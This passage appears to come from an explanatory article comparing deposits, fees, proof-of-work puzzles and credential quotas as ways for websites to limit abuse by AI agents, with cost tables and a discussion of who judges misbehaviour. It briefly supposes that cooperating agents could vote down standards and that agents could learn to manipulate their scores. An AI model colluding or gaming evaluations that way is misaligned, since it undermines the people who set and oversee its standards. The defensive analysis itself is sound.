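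The site's mistakes cost an honest user more than interest does. If the site wrongly keeps 1% of the user's deposits, the user loses another dollar, for a total of $1.41. If it catches 80% of abusive actions, someone who carries out 10,000 loses $80.

A deposit of size D costs an honest user (h + rt) × D per action, where h is the chance of losing it by mistake, r is the yearly interest rate and t is the number of years until the site returns it. It deters a profit-seeker if q × D exceeds the margin, where q is again the chance of a penalty.

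For the fraud that earns 20 cents a message, with q at 80%, the deposit has to be at least 25 cents. The next table compares this with a fee and a puzzle for someone who writes to 300 strangers a month:

| Charge per message | Cost to the honest writer per month | Average cost to the fraudster per message |
|---|---|---|
| Five-hour puzzle | 1,500 hours of computing, worth $60 | 20 cents |
| 20-cent fee | $60 | 20 cents |
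| 25-cent deposit | $1.06, with $75 tied up | 20 cents |

All three would cancel the fraudster's profit, but the puzzle would need more than two processors running all month. The deposit is by far the cheapest for the honest writer, if they have $75 to spare.

The result depends heavily on q. If the site catches only one fraudulent message in ten, the deposit has to rise to $2, and the honest writer has $600 tied up. Victims of fraud may also complain only after the site has returned the deposit. If the site held deposits longer, it would catch more of these cases but tie up more money. Somebody who pays deposits from a stolen wallet may not mind losing them.

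Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, suggests that agents deposit computing power, either as hours on a graphics processor or as credits for a language model. An agent would lose its deposit if it broke a contract or failed a later safety test. If it behaved well, the computing power would still be available for something useful, unlike the work spent on a puzzle. But attackers who steal cloud accounts could deposit stolen computing power.

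In the same proposal, agents take tests of whether they follow constraints, resist false information and respond well to ethical conflicts. An agent's worst result determines how large a contract it may accept, and that limit shrinks over time unless the agent passes again. Baxi leaves the detailed rules for the deposits to later work, so compute bonds are still only an idea.

Some payment systems already lock up money in advance as prepayment. In the Machine Payments Protocol, built by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, an agent can place money in escrow and draw on it as it buys services, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. The agent does not lose this money for bad behaviour.

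### Who decides what counts as abuse?

Quotas that shrink after bad behaviour and deposits that a site can keep both require someone to decide whether an agent has misbehaved. The website is the obvious candidate because it sees the requests, but if it also keeps the lost deposits, it earns money by finding abuse. Recipients who keep the deposits on unwanted messages have the same incentive. Giving the money to a charity would remove that direct incentive, though a site could still punish agents that work for its competitors.

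Baxi considers who should set the standards for agents. Large companies may gain influence over a central authority. If participants vote, agents that work together could vote for lower standards. If a formula sets the standard from the scores of existing agents, those agents may learn to manipulate the scores.

Deciding whether an agent should lose its deposit is easiest when a program can check the rule. A site can announce that it will keep the deposit of any agent that makes more than ten requests a second, and both sides can count the requests. It is much harder to settle whether a thank-you email is kind or a nuisance. Deposits are therefore better suited to preventing overloading and scraping than persuasion or fraud, unless somebody provides a cheap way to appeal.

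### Where a puzzle is still useful

The table sets the main limits against the four questions:

| Limit | Does it cost abusers more per action? | What can attackers steal or fake? | What do honest users pay? | Do they need an identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | No | Computing time | Waiting and electricity | No |
| Operator's budget | It stops runaway agents, but not malicious operators | The operator's account | Some unfinished work | No |
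| Quota for a signed identity | Yes, if sites cut the quota after abuse | Keys and new web addresses | Little, unless the site blocks everyone who shares the identity | Yes, the operator's |
| Quota for an anonymous credential | Yes, if sites revoke it after abuse | Accounts and credentials | A few milliseconds per request | Usually, but only to the organisation that vouches |
| Fee | No | Wallets | The whole fee | No, but they need a wallet |
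| Deposit | Yes, if the judge is accurate | Wallets | Interest and mistakes | No, but they need a wallet |

Puzzles are most useful for visitors who have no account, wallet or credential, or who want to stay anonymous. They work best against overload, which is how Tor uses them. A website could admit agents with credentials immediately and require a puzzle from everyone else only while it is busy.

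A puzzle can also protect the other systems from overload. A website takes about 1.8 milliseconds to check an anonymous credential, so 560 fake credentials a second would keep one processor core busy. If each request also had to include a solved difficulty-5 hash puzzle, an attacker using ordinary processors would need about 12 cores for every core they kept busy. An attacker with a graphics card would need far less hardware, which is a reason to use a memory-dependent puzzle such as Equi-X.

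In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent can get a credential worth three requests by logging in or by solving a puzzle, so a stranger could try the service without an account. If each puzzle takes 43 seconds, an attacker would need 64 hours of processor time to collect enough credentials for 16,000 requests. That costs only about $2.55, so credentials earned by solving puzzles should not give access to anything valuable.

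Agent402, which sells software tools to AI agents, already accepts puzzle solutions in place of payment for many of its more than 500 tools. According to its *How the proof-of-work free tier works* (2026), each solution takes about 65,536 hashes to compute, as many as a difficulty-4 Anubis puzzle, and can be used once, for one tool. The company says this makes bulk abuse expensive, but a million solutions cost about 1.5 cents in processor time.

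Agent402 can keep the free tier's charge this small because most of the tier's tools, such as those that convert units or format text, cost very little to run. The company requires money for tools that call outside services, such as web search.
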